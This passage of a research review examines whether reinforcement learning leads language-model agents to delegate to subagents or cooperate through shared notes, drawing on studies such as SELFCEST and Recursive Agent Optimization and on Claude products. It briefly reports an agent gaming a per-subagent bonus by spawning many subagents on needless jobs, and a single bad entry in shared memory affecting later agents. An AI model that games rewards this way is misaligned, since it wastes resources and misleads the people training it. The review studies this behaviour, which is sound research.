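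This is good causal evidence that starting habits affect what RL can achieve, at least for two small models and mostly on one puzzle. In the same study, habits present at the start didn't always survive. When the fine-tuning examples displayed four habits, RL strengthened backtracking and checking but weakened working backwards and subgoal setting (breaking a problem into smaller steps). Subgoal setting is the closest of the four to delegation. It persisted when the examples paired it with backtracking alone, so whether it survived depended on which other habits the model had.

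*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) came closer to testing a starting rate of zero. Qu defined two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit. Each test problem required a sequence of two to four operations that included both kinds. Three small models learned each operation almost perfectly but never saw the two combined. None of them solved any of 150 test problems in 64 attempts each. Qu then gave each model 150 GRPO updates, rewarding only fully correct sequences, and repeated the training with three random seeds.

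| Model | Success before RL | Success after RL | Before RL, after 100 combined examples | After RL, after 100 combined examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 | 0 | 6.4% | 45.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0 | 0 | 4.6% | 31.1% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0 | 47.6% | 54.8% | 97.9% |

Gemma may only appear to be an exception. Qu later checked the training logs and found that, before RL began, Gemma had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. That success rate was too low to show up in the test, but it apparently gave RL enough successes to reinforce. Qu found this explanation after seeing the result, so it needs a new test.

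Delegation is also a sequence of this kind. An agent has to write a brief, call a tool, wait for the reply and use it. A model may be good at each step but almost never combine them, in which case an outcome reward has almost nothing to reinforce. A hundred examples of the whole sequence might then help more than any amount of practice at the separate steps, though this study did not test agents.

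Pretraining data can also supply the first examples. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) built models of 100 million parameters from scratch on artificial arithmetic problems, so they knew exactly what each model had seen. They varied how much of the pretraining data used a second type of story setting, always with very simple problems, and then applied the same RL to every model. RL failed to carry the skill over to the second setting when that setting made up none or only 0.1 per cent of the data, but at 1 per cent it succeeded even on problems with twenty operations. The 1 per cent is a share of the pretraining text, not the rate at which a model shows the behaviour before RL. Still, the experiment suggests how a small amount of human writing about dividing up work could give RL enough to build on.

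### Does RL create abilities or sharpen them?

The case for sharpening, in which RL only makes existing solutions more frequent, rests largely on *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The paper compares models before and after RL by pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. The RL versions did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one of these benchmarks, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its RL version by about 9 per cent at 128 attempts. In another run, success on the training problems at the first attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

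A model that gets hundreds of tries at a problem can reach the right answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems in one set that the models could solve. The base model had solved 25 of these problems, and had produced at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of them. Distillation, in which a model learns from the written reasoning of a stronger one, did extend what a model could solve.

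RL may change only a few of a model's choices. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* had a base model write answers but used the RL version's top token wherever the two models' top choices differed, which was at about 4 per cent of positions. This recovered 90.5 per cent of the gain from RL. Forcing answers to begin with "Alright" recovered 35 per cent. The study concerned mathematics, but it shows that a few choices can have a large effect. Starting a subagent is one such choice, and RL could make it common without changing much else in the model.

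Yue and colleagues left open whether training over many turns with an environment would give a different result, and several later studies report that it does:

- *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) found that the RL version stayed ahead of its base model as the number of attempts grew.
- *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) varied both the number of attempts and the number of turns an agent could take. RL widened the range of solvable problems on tasks that combine several uses of tools, and most of the improvement came from reasoning rather than from finding information.
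- *KARL* (2026), which trained search agents, reports that some training questions with no success in 16 attempts became solvable after a round of RL.

The KARL result is weaker than it sounds. A model that solves a question 2 per cent of the time will fail all of 16 attempts about 72 per cent of the time, so the model may already have been able to solve many of those questions. This objection applies less to the comparisons that use more attempts. The tool-using studies are more relevant to delegation.

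The studies disagree partly because their tasks differ in how far they go beyond what the models already know. In Zhang and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, RL raised only first-attempt success on problems as long as those in pretraining. When they trained on slightly longer problems, which the base model still solved occasionally, RL also raised success within 128 attempts, by up to 42 percentage points. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) reported a similar pattern. A model that had learned the component skills separately acquired new combinations through RL, but a model that had already memorised the combinations only became more consistent.

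Neither side claims that RL can reward behaviour that never occurs. Policy-gradient methods learn from the current model's own attempts, so RL could turn occasional, clumsy delegation into skilled orchestration that the original model wasn't capable of. It would be reasonable to call that creating a new skill, but the first attempts would have to come from instructions, earlier training or chance.

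### Who gets the reward when agents share notes?

The calculation above assumed that the agent that delegates also receives the benefit. This holds for an orchestrator, whose own answer improves when a subagent does good work, but often not for peers that can read and write in a common folder but have separate tasks and scores.

Suppose one agent finds a website that lists chief executives by year and leaves a note about it in a shared folder. Another agent reads the note, saves twenty searches and gets a better score. Training then strengthens what the reader did, including opening the folder and following the advice. The writer's score depends on its own answer, which the note didn't improve, and writing the note used up steps. D is therefore positive for the reader and zero or slightly negative for the writer.

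Although both agents are copies of one model, rewarding the reader does not directly reinforce the other agent's writing. The update changes the weights for every copy, but it is based on the reader's attempt, which includes the reading and not the other agent's writing. Writing can still be reinforced indirectly. If the reader also adds its own note before it succeeds, the update reinforces writing that note too. And if the model has learned reading and writing as a single habit of using the folder, strengthening one may strengthen the other.

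Under GRPO, an agent can lower its own advantage by helping others. Suppose eight agents attempt the same task and four succeed, which gives each successful agent an advantage of +1. If a note from one of them helps two more agents succeed, the mean reward rises to 0.75 and the helper's advantage falls to 0.58, although its own answer is as good as before. If the note helps everyone succeed, the helper's advantage falls to zero. If the helper itself fails but its note helps two more agents succeed, its advantage falls from −1 to −1.73. Helping an agent on a different task doesn't have this effect, because GRPO never compares the two agents.

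Writing does help the writer earn reward in three common situations. In one, the note serves as the writer's own memory. *Learning Policies with External Memory* studied agents that couldn't tell from their current observation what to do next. In one problem, an agent moves back and forth between a loading point and an unloading point, and a single bit of external memory is enough to tell it which way to go. The agent has an incentive to set the bit because it will read it later. A language-model agent with a limited context window has the same reason to write down what it has learned. If it writes where others can see, they benefit too, even though nobody rewarded communication.

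Writing a message also raises an agent's reward if it brings a reply in time to help. RL can then strengthen asking, but only if another agent answers. Answering has the original problem that it helps somebody else, so that habit would have to come from elsewhere, perhaps from training in which agents cooperated on a joint task.

Finally, developers can give the whole team one reward. The best-known example is OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment, described in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019). Teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers played in a simulated space with walls, boxes and ramps. Every hider received +1 when all the hiders were out of sight and −1 when a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers received the opposite. The only other reward signal was a penalty for leaving the play area, so the agents got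 nothing for touching an object or for working together.

After about 25 million games the hiders began to build shelters from boxes. Another 75 million games later the seekers learned to climb in with ramps, and after 10 million more the hiders learned to lock the ramps away. By 380 million games the seekers were riding on top of boxes to get over the walls, which the researchers hadn't expected, and the hiders responded by locking the boxes first. The hiders also split up the work, often carrying separate boxes to the building site. Teams of two locked 25 per cent more boxes than a single hider could, and teams of three locked 36 per cent more.

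Nobody programmed that division of labour, but the team reward made each hider's score depend on what the others did, so cooperation raised scores from the start. The agents shared one set of weights in the main experiments, though agents with separate weights went through the same six stages more slowly. The agents began with no knowledge of human behaviour and needed hundreds of millions of games. A language model is trained on many descriptions of people sharing out work, so it may need far fewer attempts.

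In earlier experiments, agents without a shared reward mostly failed to learn to communicate. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (2019), agents with separate payoffs didn't learn to communicate under any fixed payoff table the researchers tried. Useful signals appeared when the payoffs changed randomly each round and the agents' interests partly overlapped. Such failures can happen because a sender shares only what benefits itself and receivers then stop paying attention, according to the review *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020).

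Agents can fail to start communicating even when both would gain from it. Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019), in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, attribute this partly to a joint exploration problem, because a speaker has to send something informative while a listener is trying to use it. *Mind model seems necessary for the emergence of communication* gives a small example where sending a signal carries a penalty. The listener doesn't yet understand the signals, so the speaker learns that they aren't worth sending and stops before the listener can learn what they mean. Eccles and colleagues eased the exploration problem by biasing speakers towards sending informative signals and listeners towards reacting to them.

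Language models don't face that obstacle in the same form, because they already share a written language and can use a clear note the first time they see one. They still have the incentive problem. If agents with separate scores keep writing notes that help only others, reward for the writer's own result explains the behaviour poorly, and a habit learned in cooperative training becomes a more likely explanation.

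### When notes outlast the attempt that produced them

In ordinary RL, each attempt starts fresh and only the weights carry anything forward. If nobody clears a folder between attempts, the notes in it carry over too. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) describes the resulting loop, in which an agent's decisions determine what it writes and those notes shape its later decisions. According to the survey, one bad entry can affect many later steps. In a shared folder, other agents may take those later steps.

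Old notes can change the starting rate without changing the weights. Suppose a model would divide up a job in 1 per cent of attempts with an empty folder, but in 10 per cent after reading that other agents had done so. In the simple example, it would then delegate half the time after 66 updates instead of 541. The notes can also change D, because checking the folder wastes a step when it is empty but may save many when it is full of tested advice. As more agents write notes, reading them becomes more useful, and RL strengthens that behaviour faster.

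But the model learns all this with the notes present, since they are part of sₜ, on which its actions depend. It may learn to cooperate when the folder contains notes and still work alone when the folder is empty.

Persistent notes also distort the comparison between attempts that GRPO relies on. If one attempt begins with a folder of helpful notes and another with an empty folder, the difference in their scores partly reflects what earlier agents left behind. *Memory-R2* (2026) proposes a modified GRPO objective to make the comparisons fairer in a related case, where agents work over several sessions and their stored memories diverge.

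When notes survive between attempts, cooperation may rise because the model's weights have changed, because the folder of notes has changed, or both. A developer with saved copies of each could separate these effects by running an early version of the model with the late folder and a late version with an empty one. If the early version cooperates as soon as it reads those notes, much of the rise came from the folder. If the late version looks for other agents even with an empty folder, training has changed the model itself.

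## Does delegation develop when nothing rewards it directly?

Experiments show that RL can teach a model to delegate well without a bonus for starting subagents. But in each study where a model handed work to other copies of itself, researchers had already given it a tool for doing so, and in most cases a prompt that recommended it, so these studies don't show delegation developing without any such help. In the two RL studies closest to the question, the delegating agents scored better, but neither study reports how often its model delegated before and after training without a bonus for doing so. One of them tracks the number of subagents during training, but only in a side experiment where delegation earned a bonus. Readers therefore can't tell whether rewarding results alone made delegation more common.

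### One tool and a shared reward

In *General learned delegation by clones*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a model with 4 billion parameters a single tool for starting copies of itself. They call the method SELFCEST. The agent that receives the question can start clones, each with its own context window and subtask, and each clone returns at most 256 bytes of text, about two sentences. They trained the model with GRPO without first fine-tuning it on examples of delegation. Their main test was long arithmetic with up to ten operations on numbers as large as ten million, a task that splits naturally into separate terms.

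The reward, apart from a small penalty for malformed tool calls, was

R = C − 0.3 · L(n_root − 512, 256) − 0.2 · L(n_clone − 512, 512), with L(x, r) = max(0, 1 − e^(−x/r))

C is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise, n_root is the number of tokens the orchestrator writes, and n_clone is the number the longest-running clone writes. Each can write 512 tokens without penalty.

This formula gives no reward for starting a clone, but working alone can reduce the reward. Suppose an orchestrator writes 1,000 tokens and gets the right answer by itself. The penalty is about 0.26, so it earns 0.74. If it instead writes 300 tokens and starts three clones that write 400 each, it earns the full 1.0, although the agents together have written 1,500 tokens. Of the clones, only the one with the longest output counts toward the penalty, much as only the slowest branch counts in Moonshot's critical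 steps. The researchers wanted delegation and chose penalties that favour it, so this is deliberate training even though the formula has no term for delegation.

The model seems to have needed little encouragement to start clones. Early in two training runs, the orchestrator started as many as it could. Given an expression with five operations, it started five clones and gave each a longer stretch of the same calculation than the one before, so the last had to repeat nearly all of the others' work. Two of them ran out of tokens. The orchestrator took the third clone's answer and started one more clone to finish. This habit disappeared as training went on. The anecdote is the paper's closest substitute for a measure of how often the model delegated at the start of training, and it suggests that RL reduced a behaviour the model already showed.

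Moonshot trained only its orchestrator, but SELFCEST also trains the clones, which receive the same advantage as the orchestrator that started them. This brings back the credit assignment problem, and Li and colleagues found they had to leave clones out of the update if they returned no readable answer. Without this rule, the shared outcome reward did not produce reliable delegation. In five of eight training runs, performance stayed below its level before training as the model lost its ability to call tools, and the other three runs were severely unstable.

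With the rule in place, the trained model did better than the original on two of the three kinds of problem and used fewer tokens on all three. MATH-Hard and AIME are sets of competition math problems.

| Test | Original model | SELFCEST | Tokens, original | Tokens, SELFCEST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 68% | 83% | 2,028 | 1,705 |
| MATH-Hard | 50% | 57% | 1,124 | 932 |
| AIME | 47% | 47% | 3,928 | 1,850 |

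This comparison mixes two changes, because the original model had neither the tool nor the training. For arithmetic, Li and colleagues also trained a single agent with the same reward but without the clone tool. SELFCEST solved more problems for a given number of tokens than this agent or models that answered each problem eight times and took a vote. The vote is a useful control because it gives the model parallel attempts without dividing the work. The trained single agent is a weaker control because it did surprisingly badly when allowed more than about 1,500 tokens. The researchers suspect that the penalty on long answers was the cause, since the single agent could avoid it only by writing less, while an agent with clones could hand work over.

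Delegation learned on one task may have helped on another. After seven passes through the AIME problems alone, the model scored 39 per cent, below where it started. Training on a mixture of AIME and arithmetic problems brought it back to 47 per cent with half the tokens. Li and colleagues conclude that the model learned a good strategy for delegating from the arithmetic. That may be right, but a more varied training set could also have kept the model from learning bad habits on a narrow one. Counting the clones it used on AIME under each kind of training would help distinguish the two explanations.

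The paper also reports gains on questions that require facts from several documents. On the harder of two sets, scores rose from 35 to 51 per cent. In that experiment the researchers forced the model to start clones to retrieve the documents, because its context was too small. The result is therefore evidence of how well a model can learn to use clones, but not of whether it would choose to.

### Subagents that start subagents

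In *Recursive Agent Optimization*, Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) made a cleaner comparison by using RL to train both a delegating agent and a single agent on each task. The delegating agent acts by writing Python code, which can call a function that starts a new copy of the same model on a subtask. That copy can start its own copies, down to a fixed depth. They trained models of 4 and 30 billion parameters on three tasks. TextCraft-Synth is a crafting game where many items require the agent to make other items first. In Oolong-Real, the agent answers questions about very long transcripts of Dungeons & Dragons games, and DeepDive requires chains of web searches.

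Every agent in the tree receives its own reward:

R = s + λ · (average s of the subagents it started)

Here s measures success at the agent's own assignment, and λ sets the size of a delegation bonus. The bonus was 0.4 in Oolong-Real and zero in the other two tasks. The team recommends using the bonus when the starting model delegates too little and dropping it when the model already delegates enough. They left it out of TextCraft-Synth because the untrained model could already solve at least a few tasks by delegating. This decision applies the starting-rate argument, but it also limits what the runs without a bonus can show, because the researchers ran at least one of them knowing that RL had successful delegation to reinforce.

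Even where λ was zero, other parts of the design favoured delegation. The TextCraft-Synth prompt includes the advice that delegating intermediate items is "highly recommended", and the DeepDive prompt includes an instruction to make effective use of subagents. In DeepDive, a language model judged the subagents' work and was instructed to fail any subagent that passed its whole assignment to another agent, even if its answer was correct. The subagents' reward therefore depended partly on how well they delegated.

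The step limits also favoured delegation. During training on TextCraft-Synth, the single agent had 200 steps per attempt, while the delegating agent and each of its subagents had 25. After training, the single agent averaged 60 steps in its successful attempts at medium tasks. If the delegating agent had tried to do such a task alone, it would usually have run out of steps, so RL could rarely have reinforced working alone.

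In a variant closer to a plain outcome reward, each subagent in TextCraft-Synth received the orchestrator's score instead of a score for its own subtask. After 100 training steps, this model solved 79 per cent of the test problems, compared with 89 per cent for the model whose subagents had separate scores. Scoring only the final result was therefore enough to train a fairly successful delegating agent, given the tool, the prompt and the limits. Separate scores helped, but *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) points out that a score for solving a subtask doesn't measure whether the subtask was worth creating.

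In a separate experiment of 50 training steps, Gandhi and colleagues compared two kinds of bonus and tracked how many subagents the agent started. When the bonus depended on the number of successful subagents, the agent learned to start many subagents on easy, unnecessary jobs. The number of subagents grew out of control, and success on the task fell sharply after about 40 steps. When the bonus depended on the subagents' average success, training stayed stable. Moonshot had described the same problem in its own training but had published no such comparison.

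Between about steps 40 and 80 of the training run on Oolong-Real, the agent stopped sending out pieces of the transcript and printed the whole text into its own context window, which then overflowed. It soon went back to delegating, apparently because working alone had failed. But the delegation bonus was active in that run, so it may also have contributed to the return.

By the end of training, the agents adjusted their delegation to the task. In Oolong-Real they nearly always used one layer of subagents, while in TextCraft-Synth they built deeper trees for items that needed more stages. They ran 83.9 per cent of their subagents in parallel in TextCraft-Synth, but only 1.6 per cent in DeepDive, where each search tends to depend on the one before. These differences suggest the model had learned more than a blanket rule to delegate. However, the untrained model might have made some of the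 same adjustments, and the paper doesn't report whether it did.

### What the extra agents cost

The delegating agents did better on all three tasks, but the amount of computation they used varied greatly. The token counts below include only tasks on which both agents succeeded or, for Oolong-Real, scored above zero.

| Task | Single agent | Delegating agent | Tokens, single | Tokens, delegating |
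|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft-Synth | 73% | 96% | 1,029,000 | 196,000 |
| Oolong-Real | 0.203 | 0.320 | 15,100 | 324,800 |
| DeepDive | 24% | 40% | 19,900 | 561,400 |

In TextCraft-Synth, the delegating agent used a fifth as many tokens because its subagents didn't have to reread one long history at every step. To test whether extra attempts could replace delegation, the researchers let the trained single agent try each problem up to 25 times and counted its best attempt. Its score reached 87 per cent after 15 tries and stayed there. On hard problems its best score was 48 per cent, against 88 for the delegating agent, which took about half as many steps. This is strong evidence that dividing the work helped in that game.

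The same test on Oolong-Real is harder to interpret. The single agent's best of 25 attempts averaged 0.291 and took 197 steps, while the delegating agent scored 0.320 in about 60 steps. But the delegating agent's steps were longer, and at the token rates in the table, 25 single attempts would use about 378,000 tokens, only slightly more than one attempt by the delegating team. Some of the single agent's disadvantage also came from its training, which used a context window too small for the transcripts and taught it to search for keywords instead of reading.

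DeepDive has no such comparison. The delegating agent used 28 times as many tokens and took 18 times as long on the questions that both agents answered, so it may have done better mainly because it searched more. With only 50 test questions, the difference of 16 percentage points is also uncertain. In RL, however, an outcome reward that doesn't penalize computation will still reinforce delegation if searching more improves answers and starting subagents is the easiest way for the model to search more.

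On an easy task, where the answer was in a single email, the delegating agent improved faster at first, but the single agent caught up. Once the two do equally well, rewarding the outcome in RL does not favor delegation.

### Delegation by prompt alone

Large models can delegate usefully without any training by the experimenters. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) stored a long input as a variable in a Python session and told the model how long the input was and how to access it. The model then wrote code to inspect the text, split it and send pieces to another model. In the main version, the second model replies once and has no tools, so it is a very limited subagent. In deeper versions, it has its own session and can make further calls.

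The most informative control was the same Python session without the ability to call another model, because it separates the benefit of delegation from the benefit of handling a long text with code. The table gives results for GPT-5, which sent pieces of the text to the smaller GPT-5-mini, and for Qwen3-Coder, an open-weight model with 480 billion parameters. The model answers questions about large codebases in CodeQA and research questions from 1,000 documents in BrowseComp-Plus. OOLONG, from the same family as Oolong-Real, requires the model to classify and count nearly every entry in a long list, and OOLONG-Pairs requires it to compare entries in pairs.

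| Task | GPT-5, code only | GPT-5 with calls | Qwen3-Coder, code only | Qwen3-Coder with calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQA | 58.0 | 62.0 | 66.0 | 56.0 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 88.0 | 91.3 | 46.0 | 44.7 |
| OOLONG | 36.0 | 56.0 | 43.5 | 48.0 |
| OOLONG-Pairs | 43.9 | 58.0 | 17.3 | 23.1 |

Delegation helped most where the model had to judge the meaning of every entry, which keyword searches do badly. On CodeQA and BrowseComp-Plus, GPT-5 gained little from delegating and Qwen3-Coder did worse. Delegating at every opportunity would have been a mistake on these tasks, and an outcome reward would train the two models to treat delegation differently.

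Nobody trained the models for this set-up, but the prompt told them they were "strongly encouraged" to use the session and its calls as much as possible, and it included worked examples of code that divides a text and sends out the parts. When the researchers varied these examples, GPT-5 made better first plans and scored higher if it had seen one, even one unrelated to its task. The experiment therefore shows that instructions can bring out an existing ability. The paper reports no results for a prompt that only lists the function and lets the model decide whether to use it.

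The two models responded very differently to the same encouragement. Qwen3-Coder tried to make a separate call for everything, which led to thousands of calls on basic tasks, and the researchers had to add a warning about the cost that GPT-5 didn't need. They describe this from experience and don't give call counts for each model. Since the tool and original prompt were the same, the difference presumably came from the models and their earlier training. This is the clearest sign in these studies that models can start with very different tendencies to delegate.

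A model that tends to delegate may still be bad at dividing up a problem. On a set of long reasoning problems, GPT-5.2 scored 38.7 per cent by itself and 50.6 per cent with the session and calls. Hints about how to split the problems raised this to 65.6 per cent. On the mathematics problems, the session and calls lowered the score from 26.0 to 5.6 per cent without hints and raised it to 32.0 per cent with them.

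A smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, struggled in the same set-up. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab fine-tuned it on about 1,000 filtered attempts by Qwen3-Coder at tasks unrelated to the tests, and its scores across the four tests rose by a median of 28 per cent. Learning from examples of delegation on some tasks generalised to others, but within one harness and with the tool for making calls always available. This doesn't establish that a model would look for another way to reach other agents if someone took the tool away.

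### Coordination or a shared cue?

Agents that work in parallel can appear to cooperate when they are only responding to the same information. For example, three agents that read the same question may all start with the same website, but if they happen to choose different ones, they will look as if they had divided the work.

Letting agents watch each other is one way to make real cooperation possible. In *Hogwild! Inference*, Rodionov, Garipov and colleagues (2025) ran several copies of a reasoning model at once with a shared memory of the text they had processed, so each copy could read what the others were writing before they finished. The researchers report that models such as QwQ-32B could already reason about how to work together, take separate subtasks and check one another's work.

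This is closer to cooperation among peers than anything in the RL experiments above, since no orchestrator starts the others or collects their replies. But the copies didn't have to find one another or decide to share their notes, because each could already read the others' notes in the shared memory. The team compared the method with a single copy on 512 problems, where the single copy reached 89.65 per cent accuracy after 16,384 tokens. That is the right comparison for whether extra workers save time, but testing whether the copies benefit from reading one another requires the same number of copies working in isolation. The text the copies write can also provide evidence of coordination. If one copy announces that it will take the first case and another then takes the second and gives that as its reason, a coincidence is unlikely.

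*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) tests whether groups of agents coordinate when they cannot communicate. Ten agents each propose a whole number, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. They don't know each other's guesses or the size of the group.

Suppose the target is 100 and ten agents each guess 5. The total is 50, so they all hear it is too low. If each adds 10, the total becomes 150, and they all hear it is too high. Their guesses now rise and fall together, although nobody is coordinating. The group would have succeeded if five agents had kept to 5 while the other five moved to 15. Useful coordination in this game means agents pursue the same total while making different guesses.

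Riedl's tests use mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. One of them calculates

S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σₖ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)

Vₜ is the group's error in round t, and Xₖ,ₜ is how far agent k's guess was from an equal share of the target. If S is positive, the group's current error predicts its next error better than the agents' separate contributions do when added up, so some of the relevant information lies in the combination of guesses. Agents that provide overlapping information push S below zero, so the measure can miss real coordination. For this reason, Riedl also examined pairs and groups of three.

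A positive score could still come from chance or from habits the agents happen to share, so Riedl compared the real games with two kinds of scrambled data. The first shuffles which agent made which guess, destroying any stable roles. The second shifts the agents' sequences of guesses in time relative to one another, which preserves each agent's own pattern but removes any adjustment to the others. If the agents are coordinating, the real games should score higher than either scrambled version.

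Groups of GPT-4.1 agents given only the rules of the game showed patterns over time but little sign of complementary action. When each agent received an invented personality, the agents differed from one another in stable ways. The groups combined those differences with a shared direction only when the prompt also told agents to think about what others might do. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) reports that shared direction and complementary roles predicted success only in combination.

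A few sentences in a prompt changed how the agents coordinated, with fixed weights and no reward. Riedl did not try to show that a group outperforms a single agent. This also wasn't delegation, because no agent gave another a task or used its answer. The experiment is useful here mainly because its scrambled comparisons offer a way to check whether agents are coordinating or merely received the same cue.

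### Several voices in one model

RL can also make a single model write as though several people were talking. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026), researchers trained open-weight models on the Countdown number puzzle and on identifying misinformation. They rewarded only correct answers in the required format, but the models also began to question themselves and shift between perspectives.

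To test whether this style helped, the researchers fine-tuned some copies of Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on conversational reasoning before RL and others on reasoning written as a monologue. An earlier study had used the same two small models to test checking and backtracking. The conversational versions improved faster than both the monologue versions and models without the extra fine-tuning, especially early in training. Extra examples of reasoning don't account for the whole advantage, because the monologue versions had them too.

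Unlike a team of separate agents, the voices in such a model share one stream of text, one context window, one set of weights and a single attempt. When one voice raises a doubt, the next has the whole discussion that led to it in context. An orchestrator has to write a brief that makes sense to a subagent that hasn't seen the discussion, then wait for a reply and decide whether to trust it.

The rewards also differ, because all the voices belong to one attempt and share its score. If a question improves the next sentence, the model that wrote both benefits. When two agents are scored separately, one may help the other without benefiting itself.

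The study is still relevant as an example of incidental reinforcement. Nobody rewarded dialogue directly, but it became more common because it accompanied correct answers. Models that started with more dialogue also learned faster. A model practised in internal debate might also write better messages to other agents. Testing this would require placing a model trained this way among separate agents and comparing its behaviour with that of a model trained on monologue.

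### The parts that experimenters supplied

In every experiment where one model gave work to another, a delegation tool was available from the start. None of these experiments removed the tool to see whether the model would build a substitute from something else, such as a shared folder. They therefore provide a lot of evidence about how models learn to use a delegation tool they are given, but very little about whether models would improvise their own way to delegate.

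The models' starting ability affected how much help they needed. GPT-5 could follow a prompt and divide a long text sensibly, while Qwen3-Coder needed a warning not to overdo it and the 8-billion-parameter model needed examples. In the RL studies, the starting models could already call tools, and in TextCraft-Synth they could solve some tasks by delegating, so RL had attempts to learn from.

Given that start, rewarding results was enough to train capable delegating agents, at least when the tasks split well and the limits made working alone difficult. By contrast, Moonshot's orchestrator tended to fall back on working sequentially, even though it had the tools to run a swarm. The findings are compatible if delegation must be common and useful enough early in training to be reinforced. Gandhi and colleagues gave their orchestrator too few steps to finish a typical medium task alone, and added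 a bonus when they expected delegation to be too rare. A fair test of outcome reward would use a neutral prompt, give single agents and teams the same total budget, and count delegations throughout the run.

Model size adds further uncertainty. The RL experiments on delegation used models of 4 to 30 billion parameters, far smaller than frontier models. The studies of larger models, including GPT-5, changed only their prompts and tools. A frontier model probably starts with more of the skills delegation requires, so an outcome reward would have more successful delegation to reinforce. But it is also better at working alone, which reduces the benefit of delegating. Moonshot encountered serial collapse in a model much larger than any in these RL experiments, so size alone evidently doesn't guarantee that delegation will develop.

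## Why do products delegate when the user has not asked?

A product can start subagents that the user never requested because of instructions the user can't see, the model's own tendency to delegate, or both. The company behind the product supplies the tool for starting subagents, describes when to use it, and may add instructions to use it more or less. Models also differ in how readily they delegate, and Anthropic has described such differences between successive versions of Claude.

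### Instructions the user does not see

Suppose someone asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, where a program calculates shipping costs. Before answering, Claude starts a second agent to search the files, though the user didn't ask for one. Claude Code has built-in subagents that, according to Anthropic, Claude uses automatically when appropriate. One of them, Explore, searches and analyses code without changing it. The purpose here may be to keep the main conversation uncluttered, since Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* recommends a subagent when a side task would flood that conversation with search results or file contents that nobody will need again.

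Users can also define their own subagents, such as a security reviewer or a test writer. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* explains that Claude delegates to a custom subagent whenever a task matches its description, without further prompting. Claude Code warns users only when these descriptions exceed 15,000 tokens in total, not counting the built-in ones, so they can add up to a lot of text. A user who wrote a description months ago, or whose colleague wrote it, could easily be surprised when Claude delegates.

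A request from an earlier session can also lead a product to delegate. Willison (2026), a programmer, told Claude Code to pick a suitable cheaper model for each coding task and run it in a subagent. Claude saved this instruction as a memory file for the project. If Claude starts a subagent there in a later session, the reason won't appear in that session's conversation. This is one user's anecdote, but anyone who claims a model delegated unasked should first check the project's saved files.

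Some products are built to delegate. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, splits a big job into parts that run at the same time, each with its own subagent, according to Anthropic's *Working with Claude Fable 5 in Claude Cowork*. Kimi K2.5's swarm mode works similarly.

### Anthropic's research system

The Research feature that Anthropic described in June 2025 also delegates by design. When the user types a question, a lead agent plans the research, saves the plan outside its context window, and starts subagents. It waits for all of them to finish, then decides whether it needs more. A separate agent then adds the citations.

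The early versions that started too many subagents had other faults. Some agents searched endlessly for sources that didn't exist, and others distracted one another with updates. The lead agent also wrote briefs that were too short. When it asked for research on the semiconductor shortage, one subagent looked into the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains.

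Anthropic called prompt engineering its "primary lever" for fixing these problems. Besides setting rules on how many subagents to use, the new prompts instructed the lead agent to give each subagent an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits to its task. So instructions can curb excessive delegation. The cause of the excess is less clear. A model with no particular tendency to delegate might still use too many subagents if its prompt called for them without specifying how many. Anthropic's account doesn't include the original wording or subagent counts from before and after the change.

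Anthropic had good reason to keep the subagents. A team with Claude Opus 4 as the lead and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents beat a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2 per cent on the company's internal research test. But much of that gain could have come from using more tokens. Compared with ordinary chats, single agents used about four times as many tokens in Anthropic's data, and multi-agent systems used about fifteen times as many. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts, token use explained 80 per cent of the variation in performance. Anthropic doesn't report giving the single agent the same token budget as the team, so the result doesn't show that dividing the work caused the improvement.

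Delegation can also save money if the subagents are cheap. *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost*, an article in The Decoder, reports Anthropic's figures for a setup where the expensive Claude Fable 5 plans the work and passes it to Claude Sonnet 5. On BrowseComp, the setup reached 96 per cent of Fable 5's performance at 46 per cent of the cost. A company may therefore have commercial reasons to encourage delegation in one product and limit it in another.

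### Differences between versions of Claude

The best public evidence that models themselves differ in how readily they delegate comes from Anthropic's advice to developers who build on Claude. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* says the company's latest models recognise when a task would benefit from subagents and delegate "proactively without requiring explicit instruction". It also warns that Claude Opus 4.6 might start a subagent to explore code when a simple text search would be faster. Four Anthropic guides to later models describe how the tendency changed: *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* (2026), *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8*, *Prompting Claude Fable 5* and *Prompting Claude Opus 5*.

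| Model | Tendency, according to Anthropic | Anthropic's advice to developers |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Strong tendency to use subagents | Explain when subagents are and aren't warranted |
| Opus 4.7 | Fewer subagents by default than Opus 4.6 | Ask for parallel subagents where they help |
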